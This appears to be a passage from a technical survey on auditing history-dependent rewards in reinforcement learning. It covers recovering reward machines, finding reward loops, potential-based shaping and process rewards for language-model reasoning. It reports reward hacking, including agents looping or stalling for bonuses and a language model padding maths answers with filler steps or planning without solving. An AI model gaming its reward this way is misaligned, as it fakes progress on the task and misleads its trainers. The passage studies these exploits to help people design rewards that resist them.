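They also give a procedure that finds the missing experiment. It runs the two candidate models side by side and, at every pair of memory states the policy can reach, checks whether they predict different results for any action the policy takes. If the predictions never differ, the data can't separate the models. If the auditor then allows further actions, the procedure returns the shortest experiment that would separate them. For the coffee robot, that experiment is entering the office without coffee. The procedure agreed with a brute-force check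 on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried, and took 4.65 seconds to certify a case with about a million pairs of memory states. However, the auditor has to supply both candidate models, and searching over every possible hidden memory remains an open problem.

### Recovering the machine from data

If the reward is a black box, an auditor can try to reconstruct its machine from behaviour. The methods differ mainly in how much prior knowledge they require.

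*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the transition probabilities and the labelling function are known and that the agent can reset the environment at any time. The method uses the classic L* algorithm to learn a Mealy machine, the general name for machines of the reward-machine type. In the main example, an agent that gets a treasure map, hires a guide, finds the treasure and sells it earns 10, 70, 95 and 180, in that order. Going to the jeweller straight after getting the map earns 0.

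1. L* asks what rewards a particular sequence of events produces. The agent acts until it has experienced exactly that sequence, resetting whenever something else happens.
2. The algorithm enters the rewards in a table. It treats two sequences as leading to the same memory state if every continuation tried so far earns the same rewards after both.
3. Once every one-event extension of a listed sequence matches a state already in the table, and matching sequences still match after the same next event, the algorithm builds a machine.
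4. The agent follows the best policy for that machine until it gets a reward that the machine didn't predict. This run goes into the table, and the process starts again.

The first step is hard because the agent's moves fail 5% of the time, so Rens and colleagues compute the strategy that produces the required sequence in the fewest expected steps. On average, the algorithm queried 835 sequences in the treasure task, 850 in a task on a 5 by 5 grid, and 6,060 in an office where a robot takes requests for mail and doughnuts. In the office task, the learned machine was smaller than the one the researchers had written, because L* merged two pairs of states whose differences did not affect the rewards.

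They proved that, with probability 1, an agent following the learned machine either earns the long-run average that the machine predicts or finds a contradiction. This isn't enough for an audit, because the machine could still be wrong about histories that the best policy never produces, and those histories may include an exploit. Random play is better for auditing. They also proved that it eventually finds a contradiction whenever the learned machine differs from the true one, although this could take a very long time.

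Hyde and Santos don't need a labelling function. Their method looks for hidden triggers, the steps that change the memory, by solving an integer programme, which is an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. It begins by assuming two memory states and assigns each recorded step a state before and a state after. The assignment has to satisfy these conditions:

- Every run starts in the first memory state, and each step begins in the memory state where the previous one ended.
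- The same step from the same memory state always leads to the same next memory state.
- The same step between the same two memory states always pays the same reward.

The solver picks an assignment with the fewest triggers among those that satisfy the constraints. If no assignment does, it adds a memory state and tries again. A learning agent then uses the resulting machine until it meets a new conflict. The approximate averages over ten trials in a version of the office world were as follows.

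| Task | Memory states found | Runs used | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2 | 4 | 0.1 seconds |
| Deliver mail | 2 | 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 3.2 | 39 | 4,200 seconds |
| Patrol four rooms in order | 4 | 44 | 12,000 seconds |

The agent learned to perform optimally on all four tasks. In the third, though, it sometimes settled on one order of collecting the coffee and mail, so the learned machine left out the other order and had fewer states. An agent's good performance therefore does not show that the learned machine is complete.

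Intermediate rewards make memory much easier to find. In a second environment, an agent has to cook, eat and leave, and a longer cooking time makes the meal worth more. The solver needed 4.4 seconds when each stage gave its own reward, but 1,102.9 seconds when the whole reward came at the end. After Hyde and Santos added washing up, the solver needed 153.8 seconds with a reward at each stage and found no stable solution within 100,000 seconds with the whole reward at the end.

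To reduce solving time, their experiments also assume that the machine never returns to a memory state it has left. An auditor should switch this assumption off, because if the true machine has a loop, the method unrolls it into a longer chain. The chain predicts the recorded rewards correctly, but an auditor checking it for loops that yield reward would not find any.

L* and the integer programme both fail when rewards are noisy, because they require exact rewards. A stochastic reward machine instead gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards. The learning algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* needs a known bound $\varepsilon$ on the noise, and accepts a machine if every recorded reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the predicted average. When a run contradicts the current machine, the algorithm first tries to adjust the predicted averages.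 If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all the contradicting runs. In a simulated mining task with fluctuating ore prices, the algorithm learned the best policy, while a method built for exact rewards kept adding states to explain the noise until it ran out of time.

The algorithm can still miss memory that the noise covers. Suppose one memory state pays a random amount between 0 and 1, and another pays between 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.5 and 0.15, but with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ a single prediction of 0.5 fits every payment from both, so the algorithm has no reason to keep them apart. (When detectors rather than payouts are unreliable, Parac and colleagues track a probability for each machine state.)

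Early and colleagues work with still less information, using only a total score for each run rather than a reward for each step. They train a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden state from step to step, to predict the totals. The hidden state serves as the reward memory. They compare their best-performing design with a memoryless model on five tasks, including Charger. In Timer, the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 per step for the first half of the run and +1 per step after that. In Key, it gives a reward only if the agent has collected a key.

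| Task | Mean squared error in total score, memoryless model | With learned memory |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 0.605 |
| Key | 7.76 | 0.39 |
| Charger | 7.78 | 0.125 |

A gap like this is a test for hidden memory. The learned memory is harder to audit than a reward machine because it is a pair of unnamed continuous numbers. Early and colleagues plotted these numbers and found that runs with and without the key formed separate groups. They also ran hand-made trajectories through the network to check how the numbers changed. All the scores came from known formulas, so the experiments don't show how well the method would recover the memory of a human grader.

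The newest of these methods needs no rewards. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) recover both the machine and the labelling function from an expert's policy. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different memory states. A solver looks for a machine that assigns different memory states to the two histories in every such pair. They proved that histories of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ are long enough, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of memory states allowed. For a 4 by 4 grid and four memory states this is 256 steps, but 9 steps were enough in their experiments.

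A task of patrolling four rooms produced 414 million pairs of histories even at 9 steps, taking up 24.76 GB. Shehab and colleagues reduced this to 292,000 pairs and 0.147 GB by choosing pairs that would rule out about half of the remaining machines, which also halved the running time to about an hour. With the larger of two sample sizes, the method recovered the true machine, apart from the names of its states and events, in 96.6% of 30 trials.

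This method finds only memory that affects the expert's behaviour. The alternating-lights reward in the previous section has memory that an optimal robot can ignore, so that memory may not affect its policy. The method also assumes that the expert is optimal in a specific mathematical sense and that the environment is small and has discrete states.

### Memories that outgrow a finite machine

All the methods above that recover an explicit machine look for one with finitely many states. That covers flags, fixed orders of events and counts up to a known limit. Some memories need a different notation:

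- A counter suits a task such as "pick up any number of parcels, then put down exactly as many". Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add counters to reward machines for such tasks.
- A stack, which stores a list and gives access to the latest entry first, suits a task such as "find the treasure, then leave by retracing your path". Varricchione and colleagues use this as the standard example for their pushdown reward machines. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in, and removes it when the agent makes the opposite move on the way out.
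- A monitoring language suits rules about values that appear during the run, such as "after moving north by some distance, move south by the same distance". Donnelly and colleagues use the Runtime Monitoring Language, which engineers designed for checking running systems and which can store such values in variables.

In an episode of fixed length with finitely many events, each of these memories has finitely many possible values, so a finite machine always exists in principle, but it can be very large. For example, with four directions there are up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, different paths of ten moves. Two or more counters can do anything a stack can, but Varricchione and colleagues show that for a task closely related to path-retracing, the number of counter values must grow exponentially with the length of the run.

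The choice of notation also affects which cases the designer forgets. Donnelly and colleagues tested a task in which the agent reads a number from 1 to 10 and later has to visit a square that many times. The counting machines had a separate event for each number up to 3 and failed for every larger number. The version with a variable worked for all ten. An auditor can check one rule with a variable and a stated range more easily than ten nearly identical branches.

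An agent doesn't always need to see the whole memory to act well. When retracing a path, it only needs the latest entry on the stack. Varricchione and colleagues found that agents that saw just this entry learned the task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares, while agents that saw the full stack learned it only in the smallest. The auditor should still write down the whole stack, because the reward depends on all of it.

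### When the agent cannot see the memory

An agent that can't observe the reward memory faces a partly hidden problem, even if it can see everything in the environment. Suppose the coffee robot can't sense whether it is carrying a cup. At the office door, entering gives a reward of 1 with coffee and −1 without, and turning away gives 0. If the robot has coffee on 70% of its arrivals during training, entering earns $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ on average, so it learns to enter every time. A robot that could see the memory would enter only with coffee and average 0.7.

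The blind robot's habit suits only the mix of memory values it encountered in training. If the building changes so that the robot arrives with coffee only 30% of the time, entering every time gives an average reward of −0.4, and the robot will keep entering unless it trains again. The robot that sees the memory would still average 0.3.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the effect of hiding the memory on a simpler version of their number task, in which the number was always 1. Agents that saw the monitor's state learned to succeed every time within 1,000 training episodes. An agent trained with RMLGym, an earlier system that hides that state, failed to learn the task reliably. Without the state, it could not tell why moving to the same square sometimes led towards success and sometimes ended in failure.

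The setup of a test can also make a hidden memory look harmless. When Hyde and Santos trained a network without memory on the coffee task, it did as well as the others because the shortest path to the office happened to pass the coffee machine. The same policy might not get the coffee if the robot started somewhere else.

Giving the agent its own memory only partly solves the problem. On the patrol task, Hyde and Santos found that one type of recurrent network did as badly as a network without memory, and two other types learned slowly. Varricchione and colleagues trained a recurrent agent to touch moving balls in an order set by a stack it couldn't see. It improved on a 17 by 17 map but not on a 20 by 20 one, where an agent that could see the top of the stack succeeded consistently.

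An agent with its own memory may work out the value of a reward's hidden counter from past observations, so hiding the counter doesn't reliably stop the agent from exploiting it. The auditor should record how often each value of the reward's memory occurred during training, then test the policy from every value, including the rare ones.

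## Checking for loops that pay

Once the reward memory is written out, an auditor can look for positive reward cycles, which are sequences of steps that return to their starting point with a net gain in reward. An agent that finds one can repeat it until the episode ends. The circling bicycle used such a cycle. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions another example, a football robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. When the reward has memory, a cycle must return both the environment and the reward memory to their starting states.

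### Searching the product process

Suppose the designer of the coffee robot adds a bonus to speed up learning. Picking up a cup now gives a reward of 1, putting it down clears the record, and delivering it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The delivery comes ten steps after the pickup.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee) | pick up | $u_1$ | 1 |
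| $u_1$ (carrying) | put down | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (carrying) | office | $u_2$ (delivered) | 10 |

The search needs only textbook methods.

1. Ignore the environment and treat the machine as a graph with a reward on each arrow. (If the reward also depends on raw positions, use the largest reward that each arrow can give.) Every loop in the product process traces a closed path through the machine, so if no loop in the machine has a positive total, the product has none either. Here the loop $u_0 \to u_1 \to u_0$ has a total of 1.
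2. Check that the environment allows the loop. If its transitions are deterministic, the auditor can flip the sign of every reward in the product and run the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, which detects cycles with a negative total. With 108 squares, three machine states and six actions there are 1,944 transitions, and the algorithm needs about 630,000 small updates, a trivial amount of computing.
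3. Work out what the loop is worth. A lap of $k$ steps with discounted reward $c$, repeated forever, returns $c/(1-\gamma^k)$.
4. Compare this with the best return from doing the task.

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that picks up the cup every second step earns

$$1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.81} = 5.26,$$

while a robot that picks it up once and delivers it earns $1 + 10(0.9^{10}) = 4.49$. Each extra lap before a delivery raises the return a little further towards 5.26, so the optimal policy never delivers at all.

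The obvious repair is to pay more for the delivery. If the delivery pays $D$, delivering at once beats looping forever when $D\,\gamma^8(1-\gamma^2) > 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this requires $D$ above 12.2, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it requires $D$ above 54.5. A delivery reward of 20 would therefore pass a test at 0.9 and fail if somebody later trained the robot with a longer horizon. (With $D = 10$, the loop wins at every discount factor.)

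A fixed time limit can hide the problem. In an episode of 100 steps without discounting, the optimal policy picks up the cup 45 times and delivers it on the second-last step, for a total reward of 55 instead of 11. The robot still delivers the cup in every episode, so its success rate is 100%. The auditor should also compare how long the optimal policy takes to finish with how long the task needs.

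When the environment is random, the same actions may not bring the robot back to where it started, so there may be no fixed loop to find. The auditor can instead block the transitions that finish the task, solve the remaining product process for its best return, and compare that with the best return of the original process. If the two are equal, never finishing is an optimal policy. This comparison also helps with memories that only grow, such as visit tables, because visit counts never go back to earlier values and a search for exact cycles finds nothing, even if repeating the same steps keeps earning reward.

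Some rewarded loops are intentional. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave a simulated cheetah a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, because running laps was the task. The search produces a list of loops, and somebody who knows the designer's aim has to decide which ones should earn reward.

### Paying for changes in a potential

Charging for the return journey removes the profit from a loop. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to do this without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the shaping reward

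$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these rewards is

$$(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)) + \dots$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma < 1$, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) notes in slides on the paper.

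For the coffee robot, let the potential be 1 while it carries a cup and 0 otherwise, and let shaping replace the pickup bonus. Picking up the cup now earns $0.9 \cdot 1 - 0 = 0.9$, and putting it down earns $0.9 \cdot 0 - 1 = -1$. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to $-0.9$ and the loop earns $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ in total. During a delivery, the shaping reward is $-0.1$ for each step of carrying and $-1$ for the delivery step. After discounting, the shaping rewards over the whole delivery also sum to 0, so delivering earns $10(0.9^{10}) = 3.49$ and looping earns 0.

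It is easy to forget the discount factor in the formula. Without it, $F = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so the pickup earns 1 and the put-down loses 1 a step later. Each lap then nets $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ after discounting, and the agent can again gain reward by looping. The factor also has to match the one the training algorithm uses.

The potential can depend on the machine state as well as the environment state, because the proof applies to any process with a memoryless reward, and the product process is one. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. An auditor who knows the environment can still approve a different bonus after checking it there, but the approval doesn't carry over to other environments. (Some rewards for language models pay for the difference between successive step scores,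 which is the same algebra.)

### When the episode ends

The cancellation above needs an endless run. If the episode stops after $N$ steps, the last potential has no later term to cancel it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the shaped return is then

$$G_\Phi = G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent's actions affect where the episode ends, so the middle term can change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, an agent starts in a state with a potential of 0 and chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the total is $1000\gamma$ for the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second, so the agent prefers the unrewarded state whenever $\gamma > 10/99$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are 900 and 109.

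The same thing can happen to the coffee robot. Suppose a charging dock next to the coffee machine also ends the episode, and the designer has raised the potential of carrying a cup to 5. A robot that picks up a cup and docks on the next step keeps $0.81 \cdot 5 = 4.05$, more than the 3.49 it would get for delivering. With the original potential of 1 it would keep only 0.81, and a test might not reveal the mistake.

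Grześ's repair sets the potential to zero in whatever state the run ends, but that state keeps its usual potential in runs that pass through it. The robot then loses the cup's potential when it docks, so the docking run nets 0. Grześ earlier proposed setting the final step's shaping reward to zero, which doesn't work because the leftover then comes from the state before. Giving every final state the same nonzero potential $C$ is also unsafe with discounting, because it leaves $\gamma^N C$, which depends on how soon the agent ends the run.

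The rule also applies to time limits, since a run that stops at step 100 still ends in some state. The exception, which an audit should look for in the code, is a training algorithm that treats a time limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. In that case, the final state should keep its potential.

### Potentials computed from the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues generate the potentials for a reward machine automatically. They treat the machine as a small environment in which the agent can trigger any event, compute the best return $v(u)$ from each machine state, and set $\Phi = -v(u)$. Final states get a potential of 0. The original coffee task gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for a pickup, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, $v$ is 0.9 without coffee and 1 with it.

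The cycle search would flag a loop in the shaped reward, because a robot standing still without coffee earns $0.9(-0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09$ on every step. Over an endless run, the discounted sum is $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$. The four-step delivery earns shaping rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, whose discounted sum is also 0.9, and the robot also gets its real reward for delivering. The loop therefore gives no advantage, and the auditor can dismiss it after comparing discounted returns. Undiscounted sums would give the wrong answer, because 100 steps of standing still add up to 9, while the delivery adds up to 2.2 including the real reward.

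Another odd result is that the robot earns 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration, because that also ends the episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues point this out and explain that they can't give bad endings a different potential without losing the guarantee. Ng and colleagues had suggested the opposite sign, with the potential equal to the best achievable return. Then standing still without coffee would earn −0.09 a step, and breaking a decoration would earn −0.9 or −1. The optimal policies are the same with either sign, but the agent receives very different rewards early in training.

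The automatic potentials helped ordinary Q-learning in the two grid worlds that Toro Icarte and colleagues tested. They didn't help in the continuous environments, and when one network had to learn ten ball-touching tasks, the potentials made every method worse.

### Pay-once flags and resets

Many designers would stop the coffee loop by adding a flag that allows only one pickup bonus. Looping then earns 1 in total, while delivering still earns 4.49. The robot might still make a detour for the bonus when it has no delivery to make, but this distortion is limited because the bonus adds at most 1 to its total reward.

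The limit holds only if nothing clears the flag during the run. Suppose the code resets the reward memory whenever the robot reboots or somebody cancels an order, and the robot can cause a reset. If the reset happens as the robot puts the cup down, the returns at $\gamma = 0.9$ are as follows.

| Pickup reward | Loop | Loop with a reset on every lap | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every pickup | 5.26 | 5.26 | 4.49 |
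| 1 for the first pickup only | 1 | 5.26 | 4.49 |
| Potential of 1 while carrying | 0 | 0 | 3.49 |

Slower resets can also yield more than the delivery if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, one pickup every ten steps yields a discounted return of $1/(1-0.99^{10}) = 10.46$, while the delivery yields 10.04.

The potential still removes the incentive to loop only if the code treats the reset as a step from "carrying" to "no coffee" and subtracts the lost potential of 1. If the code simply starts again from the new state, it skips that subtraction. Each lap then earns 0.9, and the loop earns $0.9/0.19 = 4.74$ in total, more than the delivery does.

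A reset that ends the episode is less dangerous because the agent can't add the next bonus to the same return. For each reset on the list of reward memory, the auditor should check whether the agent can cause it and whether the return continues afterwards.

### Bonuses that depend on the whole history

Exploration bonuses, such as a payment for visiting places the agent has rarely seen, depend on the history, and usually nobody has written them as changes in a potential. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a condition under which shaping is safe even if the potential $\Phi_t$ depends on anything at all, including the full history. From step $t$ onwards, shaping changes the expected return by

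$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N - \Phi_t\right].$$

If this quantity doesn't depend on the action at step $t$, for any $t$, the optimal policies stay the same. Forbes and colleagues call this a boundary condition because it involves only the current and final potentials. Ng's current potential doesn't depend on the action because the state is already fixed when the agent chooses, and Grześ's method sets the final potential to zero. Both potentials can also depend on the action if the dependence cancels.

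They use this freedom to convert a bonus $F_n$ whose potential nobody knows. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step, when it repays everything:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n-(N-1)} F_n.$$

The negative exponent makes the penalty grow with delay to offset discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a bonus of 1 that is cancelled ten steps later incurs a penalty of $0.9^{-10} \approx 2.87$, which is worth exactly 1 when discounted to the time of the bonus. A penalty of 1 would be worth only 0.35, so the agent would gain by delaying it.

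When an agent chooses an action at step $t$, any bonus it earns from then on will be cancelled by a matching deduction. That leaves only the deduction for earlier bonuses, $-\sum_{i<t}\gamma^{i-t}F_i$, which the agent can't change by any action or by making the episode longer. So the bonus doesn't affect which action is best.

This argument assumes that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. Visit counts and most other exploration bonuses meet this assumption. Empowerment, a bonus for being in states where the agent's actions have a lot of influence, generally doesn't, because its value depends partly on what the agent will do next. A grader that scores early messages after reading the finished conversation would also break the assumption. The debt also adds to the reward's memory, and an agent can avoid repaying it if it can leave an episode without triggering the last step.

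An earlier conversion method, published by Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2015, turned out to be wrong. It used potentials that depend on the action as well as the state and time. Shaping with such potentials lowers each action's apparent value by that action's own potential, which can make a worse action look better. For example, two actions worth 5 and 4, with potentials of 3 and 0, appear to be worth 2 and 4. Wiewiora and colleagues had dealt with this in 2003 by adding the potential back before choosing an action. Forbes and colleagues report that Behboudian and colleagues (2022) found that the 2015 method keeps the first action of a run optimal, but not necessarily the later ones. Behboudian's group proposed shrinking the bonus to zero during training instead, which restores the optimal policies but gives up the bonus for part of the training.

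### Stalling for a visit bonus

Forbes and colleagues tested their conversion in DoorKey, an 8 by 8 grid in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and an episode lasts at most 640 steps. They added a bonus of $\alpha/n$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has visited its current square during the episode, counted separately with and without the key.

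Because the bonus shrinks with every visit, the agent never returns to the same reward memory and there is no exact cycle. Stalling can still pay. Forbes and colleagues calculate that an agent on a square it has visited $n$ times gains by waiting $t$ steps if

$$1 - \gamma^t < \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \frac{\alpha\,\gamma^j}{n+j+1}.$$

The left side is the reward lost by reaching the goal later, and the right side is the extra bonus. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, waiting one step loses 0.005. It gains 0.01 on a square visited once and 0.0067 on a square visited twice, so the agent does better by waiting. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting loses 0.01 and gains at most 0.0025.

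The training results match this calculation. At the second setting, every method, including training without a bonus, reached the goal in about 36 or 37 steps, but the results differed widely at the first setting.

| Reward ($\alpha = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.995$) | Steps per episode | Training steps to converge |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 634.8 | Never converged |
| Visit bonus, never repaid | 60.5 | 2.88 million |
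| Repaid at the end of the episode | 51.8 | 1.67 million |
| Repaid ten steps later | 37.1 | 1.50 million |
| Repaid one step later | 36.3 | 2.62 million |

The last two rows use a more general version of the method, which subtracts each bonus exactly once, at any later step, after scaling it up to offset discounting. Forbes and colleagues proved that every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimal policies can take this form.

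The repaid bonuses in the table are all "normalised": the researchers first subtracted a running average so that a typical bonus was zero. Without normalisation, training failed to converge whether the bonus was repaid at the end of the episode or after one step, with 635.9 and 634.5 steps per episode respectively. The proof also covers the unnormalised versions, but it concerns only which policies are optimal, and training may never find them.

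Forbes and colleagues attribute the failures to what the agent learns first. If the method subtracts all the bonuses at the end, the agent first learns that late parts of the episode give very low reward, and in DoorKey that is where it reaches the goal. The subtraction also grows with the delay, so a bonus from the first step of a 640-step episode leads to a subtraction about 25 times as large at the end. If the method subtracts each bonus one step later, the subtraction is usually slightly larger than the new bonus, because successive bonuses are similar. The agent then loses a little reward on most steps, and loses most in the unexplored places that the bonus was supposed to make attractive. At a slightly larger $\alpha$ of 0.025, the unnormalised one-step version did converge, and had the shortest episodes of any method at 35.7 steps. The figures seem to come from a single training run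 per setting, with 16 parallel processes, so small differences between the methods mean little.

### Potentials that last through training

A visit table that carries over between episodes raises a different problem. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) argue in *BAMDP Shaping* that a bonus that measures information shouldn't be taken back at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. Their objection is about how well the bonus guides learning, and they don't dispute the proof.

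Lidayan and colleagues extend shaping to potentials that depend on everything that has happened in training. They use the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which treats learning itself as a decision problem. The agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in, and its state includes the full history of what it has seen. A policy in this larger process is a learning algorithm. They proved that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged if and only if it is potential-based in this larger process.

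One test of this used a gambling task with two levers, which pay out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. An outer training process adjusted an agent that had ten pulls to find the better lever. A bonus for pulling whichever lever paid out first produced agents that stuck with that lever even when it was the bad one. When the count of those pulls was used as a potential instead, the outer process learned faster and still arrived at the best strategy.

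Ordinary training, which produces a policy for one environment, also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall. For example, if the potential is the number of office squares the robot has ever visited, it can rise at most 108 times, and after that no policy can gain by raising it further. The auditor should still check whether the robot can end an episode early, because a constant potential leaves a term, $\gamma^N C$, that depends on when the episode ends.

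Lidayan and colleagues compared several bonuses in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to reach a flag. The car receives a reward of -1 on each step until it gets there. A bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley helped the car climb higher at first, but the car ended up avoiding the flag to keep collecting the bonus. Using distance as an ordinary potential removed the exploit but didn't help the car learn, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. The researchers then used the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, as the potential. This potential doesn't fall when the car rolls back, and the car learned to reach the flag sooner. In this case, adding memory to the shaping reward made it more useful without bringing the exploit back.

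### Loops in people's own feedback

People create positive reward cycles too. In two experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), people trained a virtual learner by giving it feedback, and the feedback often formed such cycles. If a trainer gives 2 points for a step in the right direction and takes away 1 for a step back, a learner that goes back and forth gains 1 point per lap, or slightly more with discounting.

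Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* that the trainers weren't careless. People use praise to tell the learner that an action was correct, and they expect the learner to work out what they want. A reward-maximising agent instead collects as much praise as possible, so it can learn to go round in circles from feedback that another person would have understood.

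The repayment method can't fix this when the feedback is the agent's only reward. Once the agent repays all of it, every policy has the same return, so the agent has nothing to learn from. If there is a separate task reward, the designer can treat the feedback as a bonus and make the agent repay it. Otherwise the designer has to use a training method that treats each piece of feedback as a judgement about the action and doesn't add it up as reward.

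## Checking step bonuses and rewards for improvement

A search for positive reward cycles can miss exploits in two history-dependent rewards that are common in language-model training. One adds up a score for every step of an answer, and the other rewards a model for improving on its earlier attempt. A language model's state is all the text so far. That text only grows, so the state never repeats exactly and, as with visit counts, the search has no exact cycle to find. The auditor has to compare whole answers instead, such as a plain solution and the same solution with filler added.

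### When every step adds to the total

A process reward model is a neural network that reads a partly written solution and scores its latest step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added these scores to the usual reward for a correct final answer and trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems. For a solution of $K$ steps, the total reward was

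$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K + 5c,$$

where each score $r_k$ is between 0 and 1, and $c$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. (Training also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.) No score is negative, so an extra step never lowers the total and nearly always raises it.

The model learned to write many steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which did no mathematics but scored 0.98 and 0.97. Steps much later in the answer consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The process reward model's scores for this filler were low but still positive, and the whole answer received a reward of 146.42. At 0.12 per step, 42 steps of filler add as much reward as a correct answer.

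| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer + summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy got worse after that. Rescaling the scores to a standard range only delayed the decline, and accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes to 12.36% after five.

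Gao and colleagues also ran a test that needs no training, and any auditor with access to the reward can copy it. They took a correct solution and padded it in three ways, by adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a step in the middle, or repeating the last sentence. Then they compared the returns. With summed scores, the padded versions earned far more than the original. Two common repairs also failed. Charging a penalty for length still left padding profitable, and dividing the total by the number of steps failed when the solution repeated its last sentence often enough. (An average goes up when a model repeats whatever scores best.)

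The Clip and Delta rows in the table are the repairs that worked. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With $\eta = 0.7$, a step that scores 0.9 earns 0, a step that scores 0.6 earns −0.1, and filler that scores 0.12 earns −0.58, so extra steps can never raise the total.

Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next step's score. The second-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. Almost everything cancels:

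$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1.$$

A solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 earns $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.9$, and adding a hundred steps to the end would not change this total.

Checking the total reward isn't enough, because training adjusts each step according to the rewards from that step onwards. When the rewards are summed from step $k$, the same cancellation leaves $r_k$, so each step except the last gets credit for its own score and for the final answer. The last step gets credit only for the final answer. A model about to write its last step would therefore get slightly more credit for writing another step first, because that step would keep its score. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because clipped scores are never positive. The combination had the highest accuracy in the table, but its lead over Delta alone is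 0.76 percentage points, which is too small to show that removing the incentive was the reason.

### Scoring an answer by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the practice of summing step rewards. Developers had already used process reward models successfully to choose the best of many finished answers, usually judging each answer by its lowest-scoring step. Training on the sum instead rewards a high total. One of their training examples shows the difference. The answer has three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong, and their process reward model gives wrong steps negative scores.

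| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
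| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and all the solution steps less likely, including the two that scored well. Stopping after step 3 would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole answer. Models trained this way learned to plan without ever solving anything.

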